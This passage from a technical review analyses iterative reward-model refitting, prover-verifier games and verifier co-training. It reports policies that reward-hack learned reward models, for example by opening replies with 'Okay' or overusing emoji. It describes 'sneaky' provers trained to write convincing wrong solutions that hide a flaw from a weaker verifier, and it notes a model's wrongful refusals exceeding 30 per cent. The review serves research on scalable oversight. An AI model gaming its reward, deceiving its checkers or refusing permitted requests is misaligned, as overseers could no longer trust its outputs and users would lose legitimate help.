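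### Restarting the policy or continuing it

The one clear collapse in these experiments came from starting each round with the previous round's policy weights. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, and their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted instead, with the same sampling of preference data, improved every round.

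Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. After prolonged training, the policy produced too narrow a range of answers to learn much from a better reward model. Refitting can correct the reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still samples. Starting from an intermediate policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely didn't recover.

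These runs don't show whether refitting contributed to the collapse. The continuing policy trained for 24,000 steps in total, and training that long might have narrowed its answers just as much without refitting. The matching control would be a policy trained for the same number of steps against the round-one reward model.

Restarting the policy has a drawback too, because it discards what the policy learned and relies on the reward model to teach it again. McKinney and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested for the same weakness in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies trained on the repaired reward functions did nearly as well as possible, but in the glucose simulation, results deteriorated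 when the new policy trained for many more steps than the policies used during the repair.

A refitted reward model may therefore be reliable only for about as many training steps as it took to produce its data. Wolf and colleagues used 6,000 steps in every round, so a team can't use their results to predict what will happen in a much longer final run.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

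A reward model may agree with the gold model on average and still give a few answers far too much reward, and the policy learns to produce those answers. Wolf and colleagues looked for such errors with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares two whole distributions.

They first rescaled both models' scores to have mean zero and variance one. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change which answers are better, so differences of that kind should not count. They then compared the scores using a function $k(a,b)$ that equals 1 when two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $r,r'$ are scores drawn from the reward model and $g,g'$ are scores drawn from the gold model,

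$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(g,g')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,g).$$

The first two terms measure how tightly each model's scores cluster, and the last term measures how much the two sets overlap. With the squared exponential function that Wolf and colleagues used, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the gold model gives half the answers +1 and half −1, while the reward model gives 90 per cent of them −1/3 and the other 10 per cent +3. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one, so comparing means and variances does not reveal a problem. But with $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD between the two sets is about 0.28.

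In the configuration that kept all data and restarted the policy, the mean scores moved closer together with each round. Within every round, the MMD fell at first as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved further away. The rise was fastest in round one. The reward model still made errors on answers far from the base policy, even when the mean scores were close.

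A low MMD is weaker evidence because the measure compares the two collections of scores without matching them by answer. A reward model that exactly reversed the gold model's ranking could get a value of zero if the scores were symmetric around their mean. MMD also requires a gold model that gives numerical scores, so a team whose labellers only choose between two answers has no gold scores to compare.

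### What four rounds can show about cycling

Wolf and colleagues also explain what it would mean for this loop to settle. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that results when the policy trains against a reward model with weights $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the reward model's training loss. The reward model is stable at $\phi^*$ if

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\,\ell(x,y;\phi).$$

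In other words, refitting the reward model on the answers it induced gives back the same reward model. A 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that repeated refitting converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and $D$ changes only a little when $\phi$ does. Wolf and colleagues expect the second condition to fail, because a small change in the reward model can lead the policy to very different answers. A neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped either. Without the guarantee, nobody can rule out in advance that the loop will cycle, though it may not.

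In the restarted runs, quality did not alternate between good and bad rounds, and four rounds would have been enough to reveal such a pattern. The runs are weaker evidence against longer cycles, because a three-round cycle would have returned to its starting point only once and a longer one would not have finished.

The policy could also return to an old exploit without any swing in its average gold score. Detecting that would require a cross-play grid, which Wolf and colleagues did not report. The grid would have taken little compute here, since four saved policies and four saved reward models make only 16 pairings per seed.

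Keeping all the data makes the flattening harder to interpret. By round four only a quarter of the pairs are new, and by round ten only a tenth would be, so each refit changes the reward model less even if the policy keeps finding new exploits. Keeping the data is a reasonable way to damp a cycle, but small changes between rounds then don't prove that the loop has reached a stable point. Cycling is most likely when the reward model trains only on the newest data, and the version of that setup with a restarted policy is the one run with only four seeds.

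A plateau can also have a cause other than the verifier. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained negotiating agents over four rounds of deployment. Returns could level off or dip slightly once the agents nearly always reached a deal, because only the quality of the deal was left to improve.

Wolf's labels came directly from the gold model, so they were less noisy than human labels would be. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of their pairs to simulate the disagreement. Wolf's gold model also scored the final results, so a policy that exploited the gold model's flaws would have appeared successful.

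### Repeated rounds at Anthropic and Meta

An early experiment at Anthropic separates the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, which Wolf's comparison could not do. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. The team then deployed its best policies to crowdworkers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models, then new policies.

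To test their explanation for why this worked, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies under identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The second's was trained on the same number, drawn equally from the early data, from answers that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and from the repeatedly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test covered only helpfulness, with one run for each policy, but it shows that fresh comparisons can help more than an equal number of old ones.

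The final reward model agreed with people on 74 per cent of the early comparisons, 70 per cent of those involving selected answers and 67 per cent of those from the updated policies. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart, but it also means that the reward model was least accurate on the answers the policy was producing. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training did not match the reward models' predictions.

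Bai and colleagues also worried that reinforcement learning would narrow the policy's answers and make the next round's data less varied. They partly addressed this by letting crowdworkers talk to several saved versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and from different points within a round.

Touvron and colleagues report the best-known example of a model losing an ability in such a loop. They trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model, with new preference labels arriving weekly. Until the fourth version, they used rejection sampling, in which the latest policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the highest-scoring one, and the next version was trained on those answers. Up to version three, the selected answers came only from the immediately preceding version.

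Version three of the model was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, which the team noticed by reading its output. From then on, they also trained on the best answers from all earlier versions, and they report that this solved the problem. They give no figures for the decline or the recovery.

Meta's team began to pool the policies' own best answers, not old preference labels, though people sometimes cite this as a case for keeping old labels. Each version started again from the base model, so the weakness probably reached version three through its training examples, if version two had supplied few good rhymes. Restarting the weights protects a policy from inheriting faults only if the training data doesn't carry them over. The episode shows forgetting rather than oscillation, since the ability did not come and go.

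Touvron and colleagues also used a second reward model, trained on varied public data, to check whether the main one drifted away from human preferences. They saw no drift and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later and much more detailed report from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public and tested each in a week-long trial that randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one. Seven of the eight increased engagement, which was Meta's goal. Engagement isn't the same as answer quality, but it is measured outside the reward model.

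Nie and colleagues also published roughly half of a cross-play grid. They tested four successive reward models, each trained on all the labels collected up to its date, on four batches of comparisons. The numbers are the percentage of held-out conversations on which the model agreed with the annotators, where random guessing would score 50.

| Reward model with data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
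|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model did little better than guessing on batches collected after its training data. On live conversations between annotators and the model, accuracy on later batches was even lower, between 50 and 55 per cent. This strongly supports refitting, although the product and its users were changing along with the policy. Accuracy on older batches remained good in every column of the grid, so the reward models showed no sign of forgetting while the team kept all its data. The grid can't show whether an old exploit would still work, because ordinary pairs of answers may not contain it.

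The twelfth version was the one that failed. On public users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In the public trial, the share of users engaging barely changed, and the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The next three versions restored the upward trend. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. A high reward-model win rate for a new policy can thus be an easily obtained warning sign, at least when a second set of prompts is available for comparison.

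Other measures rose and then fell. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and wrongful refusals in internal tests passed 30 per cent in versions five and six before settling at around 20 per cent. The emoji spike ended after staff changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, so Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the process is "fundamentally stable and convergent" applies to the loop together with the people correcting it. The public trials also compared each version only with the one before, which can miss a cycle. The record shows no second spike in emoji use, so that single rise and fall doesn't amount to an oscillation.

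### Refitting without new human labels

Human labels are expensive, and several groups have tried to refit the reward model without new ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) kept the original preference pairs and used the latest policy's answers only to make the reward model more discriminating. Each training step first adjusts the reward model slightly towards giving different scores to different answers to the same prompt, then uses the adjusted parameters to compute the update from the original pairs. Human judges compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter policies with the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each round's policy won.

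| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

All three series fall in the last round, including when GPT-4 is the judge. On the dialogue data the reward was still rising in round four, which is consistent with overoptimisation. Any one of these drops of four to eight points could be noise, but it is less likely that all three are. A plausible explanation is that spreading the scores apart trains the reward model to separate two answers but not to identify the better one. The runs stopped at the first decline, so it is unknown whether results would have recovered or kept falling in a sixth round.

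*Aligner* (2024) reports a problem with another shortcut, taking each round's labels from a ready-made dataset instead of from the policy's own answers. After three such rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model was more useful, but its answers were still unsafe.

The mix of data used to refit the reward model also matters. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses two kinds of automatically labelled pairs: earlier data labelled by the original reward model, and comparisons between versions of the policy. With the earlier data alone, the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness. The reward model's own test results showed no significant decline, so checking only those results would not have revealed the policy's decline.

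The most direct attempt to repair a reward model came from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's replies, which were scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The policy learned habits that raised its reward without making its replies more helpful, such as opening about 60 per cent of them with "Okay". Its score on an outside test of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising.

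Baldo and colleagues had a second language model list 20 such habits. They then built about 15,000 pairs in which the better answer showed none of the habits and the worse answer showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. A policy trained against it failed in the same way, with the outside score rising and then falling as the reward climbed, but most of the habits it learned were new.

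The preferred answers in the new pairs also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new one may have inherited some of its faults. Still, the result shows that blocking known exploits can lead a policy to other exploits instead of stopping it from exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues refitted the reward model only once. Testing whether the loop cycles would take at least one more round, with new pairs aimed only at the second set of habits, to see whether "Okay" comes back.

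## Prover–verifier games that train for checkable answers

Refitting a reward model is meant to keep its scores accurate. Prover–verifier games also aim to make the policy write answers that a weaker model, and eventually a person, can check. The policy, called the prover, plays two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. An answer key determines which solutions are correct. After each round, the next verifier trains on the wrong solutions that convinced the current one.

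### The original game and its order of moves

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, using small networks rather than language models. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question after reading a message from the prover, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, even if the true answer is no. A good outcome requires completeness (some prover can convince the verifier whenever the true answer is yes) and soundness (no prover can convince it when the true answer is no).

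Whether the game's equilibria are complete and sound depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, since the verifier would use any information to catch false claims. If the verifier sees the problem before it commits, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, a complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The reliable order is for the verifier to commit first, before the problem appears, knowing that the prover will respond with its best attack. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound pairs of strategies.

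The proof covers the game's equilibria but doesn't show that training reaches them, and the paper's experiments give mixed evidence on whether it does. In the harder of two toy tasks, the prover saw a small image containing a coloured plus sign and told the verifier, which could see only part of the image, where to look. The two networks were updated alternately, each keeping its weights between updates. To test the result, the team froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. Every "yes" the verifier gave was still correct, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover was wrong every time it said yes.

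However, the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", so the team reported the best checkpoint from the best of four seeds. A robust verifier therefore appeared at some point in at least one run, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have stayed robust with further training.

### One round at OpenAI

Kirchner and colleagues applied the prover–verifier game to language models, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a public set called GSM, then split the collection in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem.

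1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from every earlier round's prover, taking equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each.
2. Train a verifier, from its starting weights, to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The loss is the comparison formula used for reward models, plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero.
3. Train a prover, from its starting weights, by reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier. The prompt assigns the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and one network plays both.
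4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

Every round uses the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of verifier training, so a later verifier can be better only because its examples are different. In Wolf's experiments, the best reward models also had the most labels, which could have explained their advantage. The mixture of past provers acts as a replay buffer, although each earlier prover's share shrinks with each round.

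### Three reward rules

Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $\bar V$ be the average score of a batch of solutions written for the same problem in the same role. Let $c$ be $1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, and let $h$ be $1$ in the helpful role and $-1$ in the sneaky role. The product $ch$ is then $1$ when a helpful solution is correct or a sneaky one is wrong.

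The main rule, which the team calls signed relative convincingness, is

$$R=\begin{cases}c\,h\,(V-\bar V) & \text{if } V>\bar V,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a solution convinces the verifier more than the others in its batch do, its reward is the margin when its correctness fits the prover's role, and the negative of that margin when it doesn't. Every other solution gets $-1$, whether or not it is correct.

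The gated rule, correctness-gated convincingness, checks the role first:

$$R=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } ch=1,\\ -2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score-only rule is $R=V$. It has no roles, and the prover earns whatever the verifier gives.

Suppose the batch average is 0.5 and a wrong solution scores 1.3. The table shows the wrong solution's reward in each role, with a correct but unconvincing solution for comparison.

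| Solution | Role | Main rule | Gated rule | Score-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, scores 1.3 | Sneaky | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, scores 1.3 | Helpful | −0.8 | −2 | 1.3 |
| Correct, scores 0.2 | Helpful | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the main rule, the helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that convinces it. This violates a condition of the theorem that Kirchner and colleagues prove for their version of the game, which requires that a solution suited to the prover's role always get a higher reward than one that isn't. The gated rule satisfies this condition in practice, but training went worse with it. The theorem also assumes that provers can compute any function, and it gives no method for finding the equilibrium, so it is a poor guide to which reward rule will work well in training.

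### How the rounds unfolded

Under the main rule, when the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the helpful and sneaky provers both became steadily more convincing within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, then slipped towards the end of the round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. In each of the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the team stopped the round at that point. The sneaky prover took more steps to reach it each time.

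Shared weights could also have slowed the sneaky prover, so the team trained separate attackers under each of the three rules against verifiers saved from five rounds. All three kinds of attacker needed more steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all of them for 8,000 steps from round one onwards. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to the main-rule and score-only attackers until round four.

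This result is slightly weakened by how success was defined for attackers using the main or gated rule. They succeeded when their wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round, a threshold that rises if the helpful prover becomes more convincing. But the score-only attacker also needed more steps, although its threshold was fixed at accuracy below 20 per cent, so a rising threshold can't be the whole explanation.

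The more serious detail is that the team tuned the mixture of past provers at one verifier size, a thousandth, and chose the setting by whether robustness rose over the rounds. The rise at that size is therefore partly a result of how they chose the setting. They used the same mixture at the other sizes without retuning it, so the results there are better evidence.

Another check of the verifier doesn't depend on attackers. In each round, the verifier scored a set of solutions written by that round's helpful prover, half of them correct and half wrong, and picked the one with the highest score. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often.

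Under the gated rule, by contrast, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round one to round three and rose only from round five. So at first each new verifier was easier to fool than the last, although it had seen more kinds of deception. Of all the results in these experiments, this one most resembles oscillation, but one dip doesn't establish a cycle and could be noise or poor tuning. Kirchner and colleagues didn't publish a cross-play grid, which would show whether the round-three prover had returned to earlier kinds of deception.

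OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that an exploit stops working in the round after it appears, so the prover has to look for a new one. This compares only neighbouring rounds. An older exploit could still return later, though the mixture of old solutions makes that less likely.

The score-only runs resemble an RLHF loop in which the reward model is refitted, but they use an answer key instead of preference labels. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent, and solutions from all its checkpoints were then added to the next verifier's training data. Verifiers ranged from 1/10,000 of the prover's compute to the same amount. Across this range, overoptimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds, with some degradation at 1/1,000. Verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the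 prover's compute gained the most.

Later verifiers were only sometimes harder to fool when attackers used the main or gated rule instead. A rise in the number of steps needed to exploit a verifier therefore applies only to the kind of attacker tested, and a team that tests only the kind it trained against will probably overrate its verifier.

### When the verifier is too small or too large

Under the main rule, verifiers that used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute produced much the same dynamics. Outside that range, the game failed in two ways.

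At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the provers became inaccurate and hard to follow. In one sample from round zero, the prover answers a question about a father's age by repeating that it will "define some useful concepts", then concludes that he paid 385 dollars. This probably happened because the verifier was too weak to follow even a good solution, so its scores rewarded surface features. This is collapse in the sense used here, but it lasts only until the next round, when the restart removes it from the weights.

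When the prover and verifier were the same size, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Accuracy does not collapse when the loop stalls this way, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

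The team warns that better settings might make training work at either size. Both failing sizes also ran for 8,000 steps per round, while some of the successful runs had 4,000, so training length may explain part of the difference. The 1/10,000 verifier gained robustness under the score-only rule, which suggests that the lower limit on verifier size depends on the reward. The upper limit lies somewhere between 1/60 and equal size.

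### Telling the two roles apart

To explain why the gated rule did worse, Kirchner and colleagues point to a shortcut in the verifier's training data. After the first round, helpful provers write most of the correct solutions and sneaky provers write most of the wrong ones. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics.

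If every sneaky solution opens with "Let us begin", the verifier learns to mark down that opening. In the next round, the sneaky prover only needs a different opening, which it can find quickly. The verifier then learns to mark down the new one, and so it changes every round without getting better at checking arithmetic.

To look for such a shortcut, the team trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, using a new one for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Under the main rule, the score approached 1 by the end of the first round and stayed near 0.5 for all of the last round. Under the gated rule, the roles remained easy to separate throughout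 training.

The gated rule probably encourages this because it puts the prover's role first. The sneaky prover avoids the penalty of $-2$ with any wrong answer, so it quickly learns to be wrong, in whatever style is easiest, and only slowly learns to convince. Its accuracy fell fast while its scores rose slowly, which fits this explanation.

The explanation fits the data, but no experiment isolated it by varying how separable the roles were while keeping the reward the same. The value near 0.5 could also arise because a sneaky prover that can't fool the verifier keeps writing correct solutions, which would look like the helpful prover's. Comparing only helpful, correct solutions with sneaky, wrong ones would settle this. Balancing correct and wrong solutions within each role might remove the shortcut, although a well-trained sneaky prover writes few correct ones.

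### What people could check

The game aims to make solutions legible, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are right. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask whether weak verifiers can reject bad answers, and others ask whether a human can follow the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues trained for the first definition and then tested people.

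Seventy-five contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They saw solutions from the original prover, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover trained only to match the answer key. Contractors each saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions, weren't told whether their judgements were right, and worked for no more than four hours. The team collected 15,983 judgements and dropped four contractors who did no better than chance.

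People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as when judging less optimised solutions.

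The helpful prover's answers were more legible, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a prover trained for correctness alone, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the correctness-only prover. The size of the tax is uncertain, because an earlier checkpoint of the correctness-only prover might have been easier to read and still more accurate than the helpful one.

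The correctness-only run also serves as a control because it had no learned verifier. Illegible text and a sudden fall in accuracy both appeared in that run, so both can occur without a game between two models. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. After 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were hitting the length limit.

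An earlier pilot study provides much weaker evidence. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could explain any trend. Three findings about people come only from this pilot: that sneaky solutions became harder to catch, that an equal-sized verifier led to solutions people judged poorly, and that score-only training did not clearly improve legibility.

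When GPT-4 graded the sneaky solutions a small portion at a time, the average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst portion stayed very poor. This is some separate evidence that the prover was learning to hide one flaw in otherwise good work.

### What the restarts and short rounds leave open

The rising number of steps needed to exploit the verifier is among the best published signs that such a loop can make lasting progress. But the OpenAI design restarts the prover each round, which guards against the collapse that Wolf's policies suffered when they kept their weights between rounds. The verifier that fluctuated in Anil and colleagues' work also kept its weights. A team that carries weights over to save compute can't assume that the OpenAI results will hold for its own loop.

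Many of the rounds were also short. The team's main rule was to stop a round once the sneaky prover had caught up, by which point the helpful prover's accuracy was already falling. They saw no qualitative difference between these rounds and others of fixed length, but neither kind shows what would happen over a much longer run against a verifier with a known weakness.

These experiments used a single collection of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. The team tuned few settings beyond the mixture of past provers and reported no repeat runs with different random seeds. When they repeated the training with models that had no extra mathematical preparation, the dynamics looked similar. The method also needs an answer key for every training problem, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where correctness is a matter of judgement.

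### Separating the solver from the proof

Kim and Lee try to remove the legibility tax by splitting the prover's work in two. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check. The translator plays two roles. As the faithful translator, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and as the sneaky translator, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator's prompt includes the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

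The reward resembles OpenAI's main rule. A translation gets $-2$ if it breaks its role or convinces the verifier no more than the average translation in its batch. Otherwise, a sneaky translation gets its margin over that average, measured in standard deviations. A faithful translation gets the same margin if the solver was right and loses that amount if the solver was wrong.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a model with 1.5 billion. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

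| Model | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3 |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but this was easy because its prompt included the answer and an instruction to end with it. The near-equal accuracies therefore show that the translator copies well, but they are not evidence that its proofs are checkable. Kim and Lee ran no human study.

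Their printed example gives some reason for doubt. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. The faithful translation from round eight works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. The wrong solution reads more smoothly. A verifier that can do the missing sum itself doesn't need to see it written out, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* warns of such text, which is coherent from line to line but missing a step that the reader must supply. One example proves little, but an accuracy figure can't detect this kind of failure.

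The sneaky translator needed more steps to catch up in round two than in round one, which is consistent with OpenAI's main-rule result. The team trained for eight rounds but published the dynamics of only the first two, so there is little public evidence for their claim that the training was stable.

Results from later rounds would be useful because the verifier's training data gives each round twice the weight of the one before. A verifier trained after round eight would take half its examples from the newest translators and about 0.4 per cent from those of round one. OpenAI's mixture weighted earlier rounds equally. Doubling the weight each round brings the decoupled game close to refitting the verifier on the newest data alone, where cycling is most likely.

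Decoupling also removes a warning sign. In the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy may fall when the loop is failing. With decoupling, accuracy stays at the solver's level as long as the translator copies the solver's answer, even if the explanations become nonsense. Only fresh attackers or human readers could reveal that failure.

### Attempts to reproduce the game elsewhere

The 22.3 per cent in the table comes from Kim and Lee's version of the OpenAI game, the closest thing to a replication. They used a different learning algorithm, rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was otherwise too slow. As at OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. The game delivered about a quarter of the gain from correctness training, compared with half at OpenAI. Part of this shortfall may come from making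 the prover write its proof without room to reason first, which Kim and Lee also mention as a possible cause.

Their ordinary game ended in round four, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. OpenAI describes the same event as the natural end of training. It could mean that the verifier had become robust or, equally, that the sneaky prover was too weak, since its training updated only a very small set of added weights. Training a stronger sneaky prover against the final verifier would distinguish between these explanations.

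Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered a similar imbalance in *SPC*. Their sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution as a wrong one, and a critic tries to detect the error. A rewritten step counts as wrong only if a model succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time when continuing from the original step and never succeeds when continuing from the altered one. The winner of each contest gets a reward of $1$ and the loser gets $-1$.

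The generator started out weaker than the critic and fell further behind after one round of training. The team therefore matched the updated generator against the original critic to produce data for round two, and the critic kept improving. Its accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, rose from 70.8 to 77.7 per cent over all of training. The results show that both sides can stop learning when one wins nearly every time, so the win rate is worth logging. Two rounds of reinforcement learning are too few to reveal a cycle.

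The most informative independent test used computer code. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, questioned one or more GPT-4o provers and then decided whether a program was correct or contained a subtle bug. Training ran for eight rounds, and both models restarted each round, as in Kirchner and colleagues' work. Each round fine-tuned the models on earlier conversations in which they had earned a reward, rather than using reinforcement learning. The two best arrangements, in which the verifier questioned one or two provers, raised its accuracy by about 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone.

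The verifier drifted towards rejecting nearly everything in two other arrangements, one where it worked alone and one where two provers argued opposite sides. It was reluctant to accept programs from the start, and it trained only on cases it had judged correctly. Most of these were buggy programs it had rejected, so it learned mainly from rejections. Debate added to the bias because a prover can argue for rejection by pointing to a single bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

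The remedy was to put true labels back into the training data. The correct verdict replaced the verifier's own in 80 per cent of the conversations at first, falling steadily to none, and these conversations stayed in the data even if the verifier had been wrong. This greatly reduced the drift and, in every arrangement, cut the share of programs that the verifier always misjudged. Average accuracy rose in some of the interactive arrangements and fell in others. An answer key had been available throughout, but filtering by success kept the verifier from learning from its mistakes. Restarting the weights did not prevent the bias because the data reintroduced it each round.

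## Updating a reward model or verifier during the policy's run

Most of the loops described so far freeze the verifier while the policy trains, but co-training updates both models within one run. In the co-training loops covered here, the verifier is meant to help the policy, and known answers or human labels determine which verdicts are right. That fixed target should make cycling less likely, and the published failures mostly have other causes, such as unbalanced labels or using one set of weights for several tasks.

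### Choices in co-training

A team has to decide how many steps the policy takes for each verifier step. The policy has time to exploit a verifier that updates too rarely, while a verifier that updates too often may overfit to the latest batch of answers. Cooper updates both models once per step. *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gives the policy three steps for each verifier step because the policy improves more slowly than the verifier, but it tests no other ratio.

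*RL Tango* trains the verifier on every answer the policy writes, using the answer key to determine the correct verdict. Cooper uses the key more selectively. Both use separate models for the policy and the verifier. Other teams use one model for both, which saves memory, but training it for one job also changes how it does the other.

Finally, a team can train the verifier alone before the policy starts to learn from it. *RL Tango* does this for 40 steps, and Cooper trains its reward model beforehand on 58,700 labelled solutions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) covers models that write and repair web pages. It first rewards the verifier for correctly identifying which requirements a page meets, as measured by browser tests, and only later for criticism that leads to a better page.

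### How Cooper builds its training pairs

Cooper's policy answers each mathematics question 16 times. The reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. GRPO then updates the policy. In the same step, the reward model trains on one pair of answers per question:

1. A program called Math-Verify compares the policy's answers with the reference answer. One of the answers it accepts, picked at random, becomes the better answer of the pair.
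2. A language model rewrites that answer so that the reasoning leads to a wrong result.
3. The program checks the rewritten answer. If it accepts it, the language model tries again.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version, using the usual comparison formula for preference labels.

If this produces no valid pair, the reward model skips the question.

The program is reliable when it accepts an answer but not when it rejects one. Hong and colleagues tested it on 1,098 solutions, of which 549 were correct. It accepted 360, and 345 of those were correct. But it rejected the other 204 correct solutions, often because it couldn't extract an answer written in an unusual format. Using only accepted answers as good examples avoids most of this problem. The third step still relies on a rejection, so a rewritten answer that is correct but oddly formatted could enter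 the training data as a wrong one.

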